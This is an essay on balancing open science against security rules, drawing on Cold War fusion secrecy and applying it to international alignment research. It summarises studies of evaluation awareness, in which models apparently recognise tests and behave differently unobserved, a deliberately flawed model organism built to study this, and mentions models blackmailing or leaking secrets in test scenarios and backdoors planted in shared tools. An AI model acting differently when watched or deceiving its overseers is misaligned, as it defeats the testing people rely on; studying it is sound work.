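# Open science under security requirements, and what it means for joint alignment research

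## Open science, security rules and joint alignment research

Open science is the practice of publishing methods, data and results so that anyone can use and test them. A security requirement limits who may see, use, publish or work on something because it could cause harm or help a rival. Most scientists never work under such requirements, but researchers in nuclear fusion and cryptography (the study of codes and ciphers) have for decades, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly do.

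Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some projects bring together researchers from different countries, including rival states. Founders and funders of these projects must decide what to keep secret, who may join and how outsiders can check the work, and the laws of every country involved limit their options.

### Why scientists publish, and why states restrict publication

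Scientists publish partly for credit, because journal articles count for a lot in academic careers. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended that assessors reward published data on the same scale as articles. Publication also improves the work, because other people can find errors, refine the theory or reuse the data. For example, when a dangerous strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg in May 2011, researchers put its genome data online as soon as they had produced them, and scientists around the world analysed the genome within weeks.

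UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, turned these habits into an international standard, its Recommendation on Open Science. Publications, data and source code should be available to everyone free of charge, regardless of nationality. Access should be "as open as possible", but states may restrict it on grounds including national security if the restriction is proportionate and justified. UNESCO also allows partial access, such as sharing data only with users who meet set criteria, and notes that the need for a restriction may change over time.

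States restrict publication because they fear that it will help a rival's armed forces, or that it will lead to misuse, the deliberate use of a result, tool or model to cause harm. A US presidential directive from the Cold War, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), illustrates the first fear and the case against restricting too much because of it. Eastern Bloc states were acquiring American technology for military ends, and universities and federal laboratories were a small but significant target of their intelligence services. But a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences had found that open scientific communication contributed little to this loss of technology, so the directive left fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

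It is doubtful how far that finding applies to AI. A rival who read an engineering paper in 1982 still had to build the machine, whereas a published program or AI model can be ready to use. But the Royal Society pointed out that openness, as well as secrecy, can provide security, and people are more likely to find a flaw when many of them can look for it.

### Public, reproducible, verifiable

People often confuse three properties of a scientific result. A result is public if anyone can read it. It is reproducible, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the term, if others obtain consistent results using the same data, code and conditions of analysis. (The report calls consistent results from a new study with new data "replicability".) A result is verifiable if people outside the team can test it themselves, even if some of the underlying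 materials are not public.

Suppose a team claims to have a method for factoring very large numbers into primes but keeps the method secret. An outsider multiplies two large primes, tells nobody what they are, and sends the team the product. The team sends back the two primes. After enough rounds, the outsider has good evidence that the method works, at least on numbers of that kind, without learning how. Outsiders can therefore verify the claim even though the method is not public and they cannot reproduce the calculation.

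Suppose a company publishes a free paper reporting that a new kind of training halved its AI model's false statements. The paper lists every question and every score, but the company has deleted the model and never released the training data, so nobody else can test the result.

A reproducible result can still be wrong, since rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any mistake in how the team collected the data. In a project under security requirements, secrecy always makes a result less public, but how much harder it makes the result to verify depends on what outsiders can still do to check it.

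### Five kinds of security requirement

The rules that a research collaboration may meet fall into five kinds:

- Classification: a government designates information as secret by law.
- Export control: the law requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons.
- Prepublication review: a security body checks a paper before its authors publish it.
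- Limits on who takes part: a government, funder or institute vets or excludes people, for instance by nationality or employer.
- Limits on access to equipment or models: researchers may use a machine or an AI model only under set conditions, or not at all.

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. According to *What is a deemed export?*, guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Fundamental research is exempt, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines it as work that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A team that agrees to another security requirement may therefore become subject to export controls as well.

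Security restrictions on who can take part in research are contentious. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covered a report in which academics criticised stricter measures. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American AI laboratories can protect national security and still recruit abroad if they vet people according to risk.

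New requirements can also arrive while work is under way. In December 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had told labs to stop such work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and steps to make it harder for commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The clearances would limit who takes part, and the other steps would limit access to models.

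### What alignment research produces

The work an alignment researcher can do depends heavily on access to model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a guarded model keeps the weights secret and sets the terms on which others can use the model.

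Alignment researchers produce papers and code. They also write evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and collect records of model behaviour, such as a model's answers and the reasoning it writes out before answering. Some train models to have a particular fault so that they can study it under controlled conditions. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

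Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, draws on all of these. A test reveals little if the model behaves differently outside it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Some of this research is open to almost anyone. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and published their code. In every model they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary conversation, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models seldom put this distinction into words. GPT-5.4, which was used to score the responses, found no sign of awareness in at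 least 93.9% of each model's responses. An outsider with enough computing power can download the same models and repeat the work, but the scoring depends on GPT-5.4, a closed model that its developer can change or withdraw.

Evidence on guarded models is harder to check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published about two of its Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked each model after an interaction whether the interaction had been a test. The older model, Opus 4.5, identified tests 12.5% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Anyone reading only the written reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

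To study such silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues built a flawed model. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional series of models that print the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed talk of evaluation in the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The team used the sign as a label for each conversation. When the instructions identified the model as one of the fictional series, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. The team tried three families of tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

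It is still unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

### Why several countries might do it together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines collaboration as the joint pursuit of shared goals, as opposed to coordination, where each party pursues the agreed goal on its own. The paper gives several reasons why rivals collaborate on strategic technology. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Shared procedures can make a rival's conduct easier to predict. Some projects, such as the International Space Station,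 cost more than one country wants to pay.

The same reasons plausibly hold for alignment research. An AI system built in one country can do damage in another, so each state has an interest in the other's systems behaving as intended. A state may even gain by giving a safety technique away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

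Trust is another reason for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals will more readily rely on methods for checking claims about AI if they developed them together. The same should apply to a test for evaluation awareness, since a government has little reason to believe a rival's favourable test results if it did not help design the test.

Scientists already work together across borders without waiting for their governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Joint work can expose sensitive information or strengthen a rival's AI.

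### Three tests of survival

A research collaboration can carry on in name long after security requirements have emptied it of open science. It survives in a fuller sense if it passes three tests:

1. The collaboration still publishes.
2. Outsiders can still check its results.
3. Scientists from different states can still take part.

A project can pass some of these tests and fail others. An institute that admits only its own country's citizens may publish every dataset it has, while an international team may regularly publish papers about a model that nobody else can examine. A project can also pass a test only in part. It may publish its method but withhold some of its data, or admit foreign scientists to some meetings but not to the computer room. UNESCO's standard that a restriction should be no wider than the danger that justifies it helps in judging these partial cases.

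The three tests measure only openness. A collaboration could pass all of them and still give someone the means to cause harm, so assessing a real project also requires checking whether its results are secure against misuse.

### The example programme

The example programme is an imagined project that illustrates these choices. Three public institutes, each in a different country, study whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Two of the countries are allies and the third is their rival. A company in one of the allied countries lets the programme collect records from its guarded model. The programme produces five things.

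| Product | Contents | What an outsider needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods paper | A procedure for finding out whether a model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour | The paper, and a model to try the procedure on |
| Code | Programs that run the scenarios and score the answers | The code and some computing power |
| 500 test scenarios | Written tasks, each in one version that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary work | The scenarios, or a fair sample of them |
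| One deliberately flawed model | A retrained copy of an open-weight model that follows its rules when it recognises a test and breaks them otherwise | The weights, or a way to put questions to the model |
| Records from a guarded model | The company's model's answers and written reasoning on the scenarios | The records, and a way to run some scenarios on the same model |

Without government security requirements, the institutes could publish the paper, the code, the scenarios and the flawed model as soon as they finished. But an outsider reading the records still could not confirm that the guarded model wrote those answers, or that the institutes had not left out the awkward ones, unless the company let someone else run the same scenarios on the same model.

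## Deciding what to keep secret, and the case of fusion research

A research collaboration must decide what to keep secret before it can settle who may join or how outsiders will check its work. Governments treated two branches of nuclear fusion research differently, for example. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried in secret to control fusion with magnetic fields, and by 1959 they had declassified nearly all of that work. American research on laser fusion stayed partly secret into the 1990s.

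Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms and releases energy. The usual fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, sometimes mixed with tritium, a heavier one. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. Many early machines ran a strong electric current through plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. The current produced a magnetic field that squeezed, or "pinched", the plasma and kept it off the walls.

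### What officials feared

The hydrogen bomb also works by fusion, and an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) attributes the early secrecy to the close ties between fusion research and work on the bomb. In Britain, however, officials were first concerned that a fusion reactor could be used to make plutonium, a bomb material, and its likeness to a hydrogen bomb was not a factor. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) traces this concern to a secret patent application that the physicist George Paget Thomson filed in May 1946. Thomson's full specification, a year later, described a ring-shaped reactor four metres across that would produce 9,000 kilowatts, 1,900 of them as neutrons. It mentioned that the neutrons could be used to turn the common form of uranium into plutonium.

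Thomson's design was secret, so few people could criticise it. One of them was Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who knew of similar discussions at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Thomson sent him an early version at the beginning of March 1946, and by the end of the month Peierls had found a basic flaw. The electrons would drift in a way that cancelled the magnetic field meant to hold them. Thomson changed the design, but Hendry and Lawson find many unjustified assumptions in the later proposals, which outsiders had no chance to discuss.

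For a few years Britain classified little other fusion work, partly because officials doubted that it would lead anywhere. Early in 1950, the authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying. Fuchs had headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, and knew all about the fusion programme. That November a committee at Harwell made high-power fusion work secret. Scientists were not to reveal that an electric discharge in gas might produce fusion, or that Harwell was trying this.

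Thomson and Peierls agreed to secrecy only reluctantly, and someone at the meeting pointed out that the Americans knew about the work anyway. The Soviet Union presumably did too, through Fuchs. Hendry and Lawson call the decision "rather strange" in retrospect, though they accept that Harwell could still hide how much it was about to expand the programme. Because of the decision, Thomson soon withdrew a substantial paper he had already submitted for publication. He would not do secret work in a university, so part of his team moved to an industrial laboratory. Two other physicists, unhappy about classified work, left fusion research, and their project ended.

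*The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) dates the official American and Soviet programmes to 1951. The American programme, Project Sherwood, ran in four laboratories and several universities. Earlier in 1951, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, had announced that a physicist there had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but according to the IAEA it spurred on both programmes. The Soviet work was top secret. K.A. Razumova, who worked on the first Soviet machines, recalls in the IAEA's booklet that the team searched the scientific literature for plasma research without success.

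### Opening the work, 1955 to 1959

The American government at first disclosed very little about its fusion research. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), officials in 1955 could admit the government's interest in Project Sherwood, the locations of the work, and the fact that it concerned reactions between forms of hydrogen.

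The Soviet Union took a bigger step. Early in 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who ran its nuclear programme, asked the government to declassify all fusion research. He argued that fusion power was peaceful and that international cooperation would help achieve it. That April he travelled to Britain with the Soviet leaders, Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin, and lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell. According to *60 years ago*, a history from ITER, the international fusion project in France, Kurchatov showed equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs. He described pinch experiments in straight and ring-shaped tubes that had given off neutrons and bursts of X-rays, and admitted that many of the facts still needed explaining. His listeners learned that Soviet scientists had been doing much the same research as they had.

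Scientists on both sides wanted to collaborate, but many Western officials did not, especially in the United States, where some suspected a trick to get naive physicists to give away state secrets. Contact still grew. A Swedish delegation visited Kurchatov's institute that month, and in August Soviet, American and British fusion scientists met at a conference in Stockholm.

Britain could not answer Kurchatov on its own. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (The Press, 1958) reported that Britain and the United States had shared fusion information since 1956, so a British disclosure could easily have exposed American work. The two governments therefore eased secrecy together, in stages. In 1957 the United States released the theory of the simple pinch, its pinch experiments from before May 1956, and much general plasma physics. It held back any heating method that marked "a significant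 step on the road" to a reactor, so researchers could say less about their more promising results.

In January 1958 the United States and Britain announced a large joint release of fusion research, and *Nature* published papers from both. On 30 August, Lewis Strauss and John Cockcroft, who headed the American and British delegations to a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, announced that their countries had declassified their fusion programmes and planned to let foreign scientists work at some of their research centres. The conference opened in Geneva two days later. The American decision still kept secret any device that used fusion reactions and had "a weapons application". A separate decision in 1959 released all information on controlled fusion.

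About 5,000 scientists came to Geneva. Eleven countries submitted more than a hundred papers on fusion, including 65 from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and nine from Britain. The Americans also brought four working fusion devices. The countries had spent years and a good deal of money duplicating one another's research. ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* quotes Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, on "how closely parallel the developments in the different countries are".

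### The ZETA mistake

Between the January release and the Geneva conference, British fusion research suffered a public embarrassment. ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch machine at Harwell, was by far the largest fusion device in the world when it started up in July 1957. ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* explains that earlier machines had rarely held a plasma for more than a few microseconds, while ZETA held one for over a millisecond. On 30 August 1957, with deuterium in the ring and a current of 200,000 amperes, ZETA began to produce large numbers of neutrons. Deuterium nuclei release neutrons when they fuse, so this was the sign of fusion the team had hoped for.

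The experiments were secret, but hints soon appeared in newspapers, and on 24 January 1958 Harwell invited the press. About 400 media representatives came. Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, first said that the number of neutrons was about right for fusion at five million degrees, but that nobody had proved they came from the random motion of hot deuterium. When reporters pressed him, he said he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from fusion reactions. The next morning, the *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!" Four days after the press conference, a member of Parliament asked for a simple explanation of "the successful experiment at Harwell" (Hansard, 1958).

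Cockcroft's phrase about random motion was crucial. In a hot plasma, nuclei fly about in all directions, and heating the plasma makes more of them fuse. Fusion of this kind could lead to a power station. But a plasma can also become unstable and set up electric fields that accelerate a few nuclei in one direction while the rest stay much cooler. When the fast nuclei hit slow ones, some fuse and release neutrons, but accelerating them takes far more energy than the fusion releases. ZETA's neutrons came from instabilities of this kind.

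In the same issue of *Nature*, the American physicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out that the results contradicted theory and that "some unknown mechanism would appear to be involved". Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, criticised the results more bluntly. At Harwell, Basil Rose and colleagues compared the energies of the neutrons with ZETA's current running in each direction. Random motion would have produced the same energies both times, but they differed. Harwell withdrew the claim less than four months after the press conference.

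Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of the error. According to ITER's history, fusion research was doomed if it stayed secret. The dates give this some support, since Harwell had detected the neutrons almost five months before it published, and it corrected itself less than four months after publishing. Secrecy also kept the data from Artsimovich, whose colleagues had seen instabilities produce neutrons in their own machines.

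But secrecy was only part of the problem, and much of the damage came from national pride and from a press conference that presented a hedged result as a triumph. Despite the secrecy, at least one expert critic had seen the results before the public did, since Spitzer's objection appeared alongside the claim. Kurchatov had also told Harwell about puzzling neutrons from Soviet pinches almost two years earlier, and Harwell's own staff made the decisive measurement.

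Openness did not end such mistakes either. Razumova recalls that at a conference in Salzburg in 1961, three years after Geneva, Artsimovich attacked other scientists for mistaking the effects of instabilities or of their instruments for fusion. By then, though, a Soviet physicist could raise the objection in person to those who had made the claim.

### Measuring a Soviet plasma with a British laser

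Seven years later, Artsimovich himself had an extraordinary result to defend. It came from T-3, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that combines a current in the plasma with a strong magnetic field along the ring). At a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team reported a plasma of 10 million degrees that lasted more than 10 milliseconds, about ten times better than any other machine had managed. The figures were public, but other physicists found them hard to believe.

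Artsimovich suggested a test to Sebastian Pease, the director of Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, in which a British team would come to Moscow and measure the temperature with its own equipment. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how four scientists and a technician arrived in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of apparatus. They had to open the ring to fit windows for the laser beam and set up benches that would not vibrate.

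The team used Thomson scattering. *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density* (Hughes, 1962) had proposed doing this with a laser seven years earlier. The team fired a laser into the plasma, and the electrons scattered a little of the light. The electrons' motion shifts the light's wavelength, and hotter electrons produce a wider range of wavelengths. The width of that range gives the temperature, and the brightness of the scattered light gives the density.

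By early August the team had fired the laser into about 88 plasma shots. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature* that November, reported electron temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts (about one million to ten million degrees), which agreed with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible. Princeton, the leading American centre, immediately decided to convert its main machine into a tokamak, and six months later it matched T-3. Laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also turned to tokamaks.

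This was a strong test because the British did not have to trust any Soviet instrument. They still relied on their hosts to run the machine, but it would be very hard to fake ten-million-degree electrons when the visitors were measuring them with their own laser. The Soviet side kept its machine and gained credibility, and the British proved their technique on the best plasma in the world. Such a test requires a host that can let visitors cut windows into the equipment, so nuclear weapons inspectors need other methods.

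### From T-3 to ITER

Declassification was not enough to make countries work together. In the spring of 1958, as the Geneva conference approached, CERN, the European physics laboratory, began to consider joint work on fusion with Euratom, the European atomic energy community. CERN's founding rules already required it to publish its results, so secrecy was no obstacle, but Curli shows that other interests stood in the way. Britain had special arrangements with the United States that it did not want to share, and it did not want to team up with countries that were far behind it. Sweden and Switzerland feared that the public would associate CERN with the hydrogen bomb. CERN dropped the idea in 1960.

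Larger joint projects came later. The biggest, ITER, is under construction in southern France. Like T-3, it is a tokamak. It will let scientists study plasmas that release more energy than it takes to create and maintain them, but it will not supply usable energy. Its members, several of them rivals, are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The IAEA noted that together they have more than half of the world's population.

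Some of the momentum has since shifted to companies. The American Institute of Physics's *Article spotlight* (2025) cites an industry survey that put investment in fusion start-ups at about $10 billion. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so fusion research may become less open again as it nears profitability, even if no government classifies it.

### Why laser fusion stayed secret

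In laser fusion, powerful beams compress a small pellet of fuel until it fuses. In direct drive, the beams strike the pellet itself. In indirect drive, they heat a small metal cavity called a hohlraum, and X-rays from its walls compress the pellet. Both methods resemble what happens in a hydrogen bomb closely enough to worry weapons officials.

A 1964 US rule classified research on lasers with a power above 100 gigawatts or a pulse energy above one kilojoule, as well as any use of a laser that ignited fusion fuel. John Nuckolls, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960.

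Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on research by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how the US government responded when someone outside the laboratories had a similar idea. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Keith Brueckner, a former Los Alamos physicist, to attend a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. Brueckner came back excited about lasers and worked out a direct-drive design with money from the entrepreneur Kip Siegel. When he told the government about it in October 1969, officials ordered both men to stop at once. They suspected Brueckner of using weapons secrets for profit and later threatened him with jail.

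Siegel began leaking to newspapers. In May 1972 the government let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and Nuckolls published an outline in *Nature* that September. Anyone could then pursue the idea, and Siegel's company lost most of its lead. The secrecy and then the openness both favoured the government's own laboratory, whether or not anyone intended this.

Officials released the rest piecemeal over more than twenty years. The Department of Energy's list shows that in 1979 they could say that radiation in some targets compressed and ignited a separate piece of fuel. In 1990 they could say that a hohlraum had holes in it and might be shaped like a cylinder. A large release in 1993 covered most information on hohlraums up to a set temperature, and on fuel capsules that were up to one centimetre across and absorbed no more than 10 megajoules. Capsules that imitated weapon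 designs stayed secret, as did most results from classified computer programs. A researcher could now tell from a few numbers whether an experiment was likely to be open, instead of having to guess what an official might find sensitive.

### Why opening magnetic fusion worked

By 1969 magnetic fusion research had passed all three tests of survival: scientists published their work, outsiders could check it, and rivals took part. It is harder to show that opening the research did no harm, because a state that had gained a military advantage from it would have kept that secret.

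One explanation for the success is that fusion power was a long way off, so nobody gave away anything of immediate value. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that no country at Geneva could be sure it had achieved controlled fusion even in the laboratory, and that nearly all the scientists there thought practical power was many years away. An Italian official who attended suspected this was why the Soviet delegates were so open about fusion but "tight" on everything else nuclear. Curli argues that the distance from use made fusion a convenient tool of détente, the easing of Cold War tension.

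Another explanation, from the IAEA's account, is that the nuclear powers realised they faced major difficulties and needed help from the world's scientists. Newcomers did help. Eduard Hintz, for example, a young German physicist, drove to Geneva with three colleagues, largely at their own expense, and came home with new ideas. His group presented results from its own machine in 1961 and ten years later reached an ion temperature of 100 million degrees.

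Both explanations are plausible, but they apply almost equally well to laser fusion. The lasers of the early 1970s were too weak, and a power station was just as remote, yet the government kept much of the work secret for another two decades. The clearest difference is that officials could separate magnetic fusion from weapons, because a ring of thin, hot gas has little in common with a bomb, while the compressed pellet used in laser fusion has a good deal. Distance and frustration help to explain why governments wanted to open magnetic fusion, but they felt able to do so because it could be separated from weapons.

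This compares only two cases, which also differed in other ways. In 1958 Kurchatov had already spoken, all three powers wanted prestige after the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, and parallel research had left little to hide. The separation was also incomplete. Harwell's original fear was that a fusion reactor would make plutonium, and the physics behind that fear had not changed. Magnetic fusion was safe to publish partly because it did not yet work, and no machine produced anywhere near enough neutrons to make the plutonium risk urgent.

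### What a classifier should ask, and when to ask again

A classifier is whoever decides what stays secret, in a government or in a research project. The two branches of fusion suggest five questions.

| Question | Magnetic fusion, 1958 | Laser fusion, about 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could this information help someone to do? | Make plutonium with neutrons from a reactor | Design a hydrogen bomb |
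| How much more would they need? | A working reactor, which nobody had | Other weapons knowledge and materials, which some states had |
| Who knows it already? | All three nuclear powers | Livermore, and at least one private company |
| Can we hold back the dangerous part and publish the rest? | Yes, with a short exception for weapons | Only with detailed limits, worked out over many years |
| What will secrecy cost? | Duplicated work, fewer critics, lost scientists | A private project halted, and a long dispute |

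The first question matters most because a vague answer to it makes the answers to all the others unreliable. The Harwell committee of 1950 was worried specifically about plutonium, but its rule kept the whole aim of the programme secret. The rule therefore covered far more than it needed to, including facts that the Americans, and probably the Soviet Union, already knew.

The answers also change, so whoever classifies research needs to decide in advance when to review the decision. The paper Harwell prepared for its 1950 meeting recommended secrecy at least until a powerful reactor no longer seemed practical. Under that rule, the people who could test a successful result would not see it, because the work would become public only after it had failed.

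American rules offer better models. One is periodic review. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, lists a fundamental review of classification policy from 1997 and one of classification guidance from 2012. A second model is public requests. Under the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), members of the public can request the release of nuclear information and appeal if the department refuses, though this helps only if they know enough about a secret to ask for it.

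A third model does the reverse and closes research that has become dangerous. In 1967 the United States decided that work on most new methods of separating isotopes, which can produce bomb-grade uranium, would stay open until a method had "a reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities. All further work on that method would then be secret. This let scientists explore freely at the start, when most ideas fail. But when a team suddenly stops publishing, its rivals can infer that it has found something. Papers published before the threshold also stay public, and officials must notice in time that a team is getting close to it.

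The three institutes in the example programme could use all of these. They could set a review date for everything they withhold, let outsiders request an earlier review, and agree before they start which findings would make them pause publication and reconsider.

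## Sorting the results of alignment research by the harm they could do

An alignment project can avoid some of the trouble officials had with laser fusion by sorting its results before it shares any. It has to sort them for two audiences, its partners and the public, because partners also see drafts, data and machines that never appear in print.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on AI safety:

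- The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable or more suitable for sale and use.
- It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results themselves or through knowledge and equipment that the rival gains along the way.
- It may expose sensitive information about something else. To estimate what an AI system could do to a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know those networks in detail.
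- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

A publication ban does not address all of these. A rival that belongs to the project sees the results before they are published, so only a decision about what to share with partners can limit what it learns.

The paper then considers four areas of research and finds two of them, verification mechanisms and protocols, easier to share. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim that one side has already made need not reveal much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner could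 build a flaw into the checking tool and later use it to feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly contain common knowledge, so there is little to leak. The main danger is political, because states and companies often use standard-setting to favour themselves.

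Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to sort. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and much of it works equally well for other purposes. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. A good evaluator tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the methods for doing so can also improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and the instruction is now built into some reasoning models. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer of these concerns than tests of hacking skill.

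Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on judgement and did not measure how often any of the harms occur. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a risky area may still be the most worthwhile. They say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. The four areas leave out much of what alignment researchers produce, including training methods and deliberately flawed models.

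A joint project can work on models that a rival already has, which limits what the rival gains. This is often practical. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* used an AI model to score 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. In 64.4% of them, the central result needed no AI model or only models behind the leading ones. Just 2.7% depended on a leading model.

### How safety work can make models more capable

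The best-known example of a capability side effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Early large language models were trained to continue text, so they often continued a question instead of answering it. To correct this, researchers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

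Alignment researchers helped develop a method for making models do what people want, and the method also made the models much easier to sell. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this method the foundational technique of current alignment and reports that all the leading labs use it. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning as a result.

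Most of the evidence on such side effects consists of single cases, so it is hard to know how common they are. An older comment on the forum post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* noted that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had no track record of improving models, but it now has the beginnings of one. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses probes, simple tools that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, to judge whether a model's claims are likely to be true, and then rewards the model during training for claims that pass. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also uses interpretability tools during training, for instance to filter the examples a model learns from.

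Other safety work has little effect on capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added invented documents to a model's training data to improve its alignment, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found ways to reduce failures such as deception while preserving capability.

Comparisons of test scores seem to offer broader evidence. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the link with general ability depends on what the test counts. In R-Judge, one of the tests they used, models read records of AI agents at work and pick out the unsafe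 ones. Across 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on the MMLU exam, which measures general knowledge (a correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). The share of safe records that models correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

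But these studies compare finished models. They show that capable models often do well on safety tests, but they don't show that safety research made those models capable. Safety tests also differ in what they measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that tests with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often rank models in unrelated orders.

A project can ask whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want a given result. Such a developer would clearly have wanted human feedback, but would probably not want a method that detects whether a model has recognised a test. Results that such a developer would want could do more harm, but they also have an advantage, because developers will adopt a safety method more readily if it improves their product.

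### Eight kinds of output

| Output | What publication gains | What it risks | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Anyone can check the definitions and proofs | Very little | Usually nothing |
| Training methods | Every developer can use them | More capable models, and more obedient ones for people who mean harm | Details of how a company trains its guarded model |
| Interpretability tools | Others can try them on different models | Developers can use the same insights to make models stronger | A finding that points to a large gain in capability |
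| Evaluation methods | Countries can compare their results | Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | Those techniques |
| Test questions on weapons | Others can judge whether the test is sound | Help for an attacker, and clues to what a government knows | Questions and answers, but not topics, scoring rules or results |
| Deliberately flawed models | Others can test their tools on a known fault | A harmful model that is ready to run | The weights, if the fault is dangerous |
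| Model weights | Outsiders can study the whole model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | The weights of guarded models |
| Incident records | Others can prevent the same failure | Exposure of users, company secrets and attacks that still work | Names, secrets and details of unsolved weaknesses |

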